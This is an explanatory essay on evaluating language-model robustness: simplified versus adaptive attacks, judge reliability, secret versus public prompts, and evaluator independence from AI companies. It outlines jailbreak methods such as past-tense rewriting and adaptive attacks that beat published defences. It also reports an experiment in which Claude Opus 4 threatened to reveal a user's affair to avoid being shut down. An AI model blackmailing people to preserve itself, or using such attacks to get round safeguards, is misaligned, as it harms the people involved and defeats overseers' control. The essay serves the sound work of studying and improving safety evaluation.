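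Simplified tests are less realistic, an objection Schwinn and colleagues raise themselves. In practice, attackers have to get past a whole product, including filters on the input and output and systems that watch for suspicious users. Simplified tests can also miss entire kinds of attack. Some image classifiers that resisted tiny pixel changes failed when somebody changed the colours. In 2024, researchers found that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models. Automated attacks had missed that weakness before people discovered it, and a search for a hidden key would probably have missed it too.

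Some of the checks are also less exact than they seem. A program that searches for slurs will flag a response that mentions one to explain why it is offensive. Measuring the probability of an affirmative reply has a more serious flaw. Beyer and colleagues, including Schwinn, point out that a response can open affirmatively without giving harmful help.

Schwinn and colleagues offer these tests as a complement to realistic ones, and they work well in that role. They can show that one search method finds a target faster than another with the same resources. A researcher would still need realistic requests and a judge checked against human labels to claim that the faster method also gets a product to give more harmful help.

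### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks is easy to standardise, but developers can train against it. Real attackers study a defence and change their approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

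Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge can't explain the result. These defences date from 2025 or earlier, and the result doesn't give a failure rate for current products. Athalye and colleagues found the same thing for image classifiers in 2018, with different models and defences, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Fixed attacks are still useful because a system that fails against them is certainly weak, and rerunning them after each update can show whether an old weakness has returned. But a good score on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of robustness. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken.

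Adaptive attacks make defences harder to compare. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and say that the resulting attack success rates (ASRs) aren't necessarily comparable across defences. If one defence has an ASR of 71% and another 95%, the difference might come from the defences, the test sets or how well the attackers understood each defence.

It therefore makes more sense to standardise the conditions of the attack than the attack itself. A protocol could give attackers the same description of each defence and the same number of queries, hours and dollars, and let them choose the method. It could also require that the final judge be one the attackers never used during development, and that people confirm the successes. Beyer and colleagues say that a fair comparison has to fix either the budget or the success rate. Fixing the success rate would mean comparing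 the budget needed to reach, for example, an ASR of 50%.

Researchers disagree about whether to limit the attacker's budget at all. Nasr and colleagues allow attackers a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours. A low limit would hide such a weakness. Reporting the ASR at several budgets, including a very large one, would satisfy both sides, although few academic groups could pay for the largest.

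Attackers with equal budgets can also differ in skill. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The effort wasn't equal, since hundreds of people have many more chances than one program, but the result shows how much an evaluation with only automated attacks could miss.

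Evaluators could check the attackers by including a reference system with a known weakness, like the model with the hidden key. If a team can't break the reference system within the budget, its failure to break the product is weak evidence that the product is robust. The same team should attack all the products in a comparison, in random order, because attackers learn as they go.

### Publishing the prompts or keeping them secret

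Published test prompts can end up in a developer's training data, deliberately or by accident. Publication may also spread dangerous material. The requests usually contain little that would help a criminal, but working attacks and the responses to them can contain much more.

A drawback of keeping a test secret is that outsiders can't check it. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that some supposedly harmful prompts were harmless, but they could do this only because the prompts were public. If that set had been private, readers would have seen only a high attack success rate.

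Keeping prompts private doesn't fully prevent contamination either, because an evaluator who tests a hosted model sends every prompt to the provider. Scale AI's attackers had practised mainly on three models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The company acknowledged that earlier attacks might have entered those models' training data, which would make the models look safer. It added that the attackers' knowledge of the models' weaknesses could also have made them look less safe.

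Publishing half of the prompts, as Scale AI does with Fortress, is a reasonable compromise and lets evaluators test for contamination. Suppose a system fails on 5% of 500 public prompts and on 12% of 500 private ones that the evaluator drew at random from the same pool. The gap of 7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A more likely explanation is that the system was trained on the public prompts, especially if other systems show no such gap.

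Two further steps would make private prompts easier to trust. An independent reviewer could read a random sample and report how many violate the stated policy. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When the evaluator retires the prompts and releases them a year later, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones tested. Neither step works for prompts too dangerous to release or to show to an outside reviewer, so readers have to trust the evaluator about those.

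### Models that change or disappear

A provider can change a hosted model, or the filters around it, at any time. In 2023, researchers found attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones, and some providers soon blocked those attacks. Schwinn and colleagues say that outsiders still can't tell whether the models became more robust or the providers hid the weakness. Hosted judges can change too, and a new version can alter the measured attack success rate even when the target system hasn't changed.

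For judges, the best option is to use a model with public weights, which an evaluator can keep indefinitely, and to add a private judge if manipulation is likely. For target systems, Schwinn and colleagues recommend more academic research on open models. They also ask companies to give researchers access to fixed versions that stay available for a guaranteed period.

Open models suit research on attack methods, but testing them doesn't show a bank whether the chat product it has bought is safe. Testing a fixed research version wouldn't fully show that either if customers have moved to a newer one. Results for a product go out of date, so evaluators have to repeat the test after significant updates.

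Access to a model can end suddenly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* describes how, in 2025, the two companies gave each other access to versions of their models with fewer safeguards. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access, alleging that OpenAI had violated its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Outside researchers usually don't get such versions, so they can't repeat the tests.

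Researchers who send harmful requests through an ordinary account also look like abusers, and the provider may suspend them halfway through a test. If they sent the requests category by category, they will have no results for the last categories. If they sent them in random order, they will still have a smaller random sample. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for broad access to models and protection from company sanctions. A provider could grant this protection by registering evaluators and exempting their accounts from suspension, while still recording when its systems would have suspended an ordinary user.

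### Cost and credit

Independent researchers corrected many bad results in the image-classifier literature. Schwinn and colleagues cite work that broke more than 50 published defences. They doubted that the same would happen with language models, because attacks are slower and models cost more to run. Tests by Nasr and colleagues show that such corrections are still possible, but that team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a small university group would struggle to do the same.

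Shared software could reduce these costs, yet many researchers write their own. In the experience of Beyer and colleagues, existing toolkits are often inflexible, unreliable and so complex that they hide the underlying problems. Improving them takes years of maintenance, for which academics get little credit, so a researcher who needs publications will write a new attack before fixing existing code.

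Authors also benefit from particular results. Researchers who publish an attack want a high ASR and have little reason to replace a lenient judge, while those who publish a defence want a low ASR and have little reason to look for a stronger attack. Schwinn and colleagues argue that academics are freer than companies to test systems rigorously, because they don't have to balance safety against a product's usefulness or protect a commercial defence. Academics do face less commercial pressure, but they depend on publishing, which can also distort results.

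Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that ignore good practice, and conference organisers to write specific requirements for each subfield. This could work fairly quickly, because authors need to get papers accepted. But reviewers would need to know the subject well enough to recognise a weak attack or an unchecked judge. Nasr and colleagues suggest that researchers who propose a defence spend time trying to break it by hand and make it easy for others to attack. Releasing the code takes little effort and lets somebody with an incentive to break the defence test the claim.

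### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

This problem is worse for outside evaluators, because the company under test controls their access. NPR reported in September 2026 that no standards govern how evaluators and AI companies work together or what evaluators' reports contain. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of testing and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

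A shorter robustness test gives evaluators a smaller attack budget. If a team needs ten days on average to find a working attack, and the chance of finding one is the same every day, it has about a 33% chance of succeeding within four days and an 86% chance within 20. A company could therefore make its product look more robust just by giving evaluators less time.

Money and personal ties also make agreement difficult. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, whose staff have access similar to that of employees. NPR reports that Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic adds that there is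 no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It added that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with those companies' employees. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators will probably have encountered company staff before, because the work requires expertise. Rules can forbid some conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. For personal ties in such a small field, disclosure is more realistic than a ban.

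Companies may also influence what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who say Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text but does redact confidential information.

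About a week later, Anthropic had agreed to more open terms with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, including SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

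The need for a company's approval matters even if the company never refuses it, because readers can't tell whether an unfavourable result is missing. A public register of evaluations, with an entry made before each test begins, would at least reveal tests that never led to a report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that changing the balance of power would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but, by NPR's account, doesn't require them.

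### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, give an internal team the power to check that these controls work, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

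Under the accord, outsiders should have a role in testing, which is a real change for companies that until now did most of it themselves. But the accord is voluntary, and it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. One company could hire an evaluator to run fixed attacks for four days, another could hire one to run adaptive attacks for three months, and both could claim to have kept the pledge.

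The companies have also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings could produce a shared attack budget or a rule for checking judges, but the companies would be setting the tests for their own models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair while companies choose their own evaluators.

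### The case against stricter protocols

Each requirement makes a protocol harder to follow, and a demanding protocol might leave only large companies and their contractors able to publish results. Beyer and colleagues take this objection seriously and give several arguments for tolerating imperfect tests. Small tests let researchers try ideas quickly, and they are enough when an effect is large. In one study of ordinary capabilities, 100 carefully chosen questions gave a reliable estimate of models' scores on a benchmark with more than 15,000.

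Progress can also continue with poor metrics. Researchers have criticised the standard measures of image quality for bias and for disagreeing with human perception, but image generators improved rapidly. Beyer and colleagues also cite evidence that architectural improvements found on one dataset often carry over to others.

Even a single demonstration can be useful. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that the user planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had set out to produce this behaviour and kept removing the model's other options. UK AISI criticised such research in 2025 for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Aengus Lynch, who led the experiment, defended it as a way to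 educate people about the risks. The experiment is good evidence that the model could make such a threat, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so in normal use.

These arguments hold for exploratory research, where a mistaken result wastes some time and later work can correct it. They are weaker for robustness than for image generation, because anyone can see that a generated picture is bad, whatever its score, while a missed jailbreak goes unnoticed until someone finds it. The history of defences for image classifiers, the closest precedent, is also evidence against them.

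The defence fails completely when a company uses a small test to decide whether to release a product. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, tests each on 100 harmful requests and releases the one with the fewest failures. If every version has a true failure rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of them fails no more than once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.037)^{20} = 0.53$$

where 0.037 is the chance that a single version fails at most once in 100 requests. More than half the time, the developer would release a model with a measured failure rate of 1% or less and a true rate of 5%. As a way to find a much better training method, the same test would work well, since a version that had cut failures from 50% to 5% would stand out immediately. Before release, the developer needs to test the chosen version again on new requests, with enough of them to rule out a failure rate it wouldn't accept.
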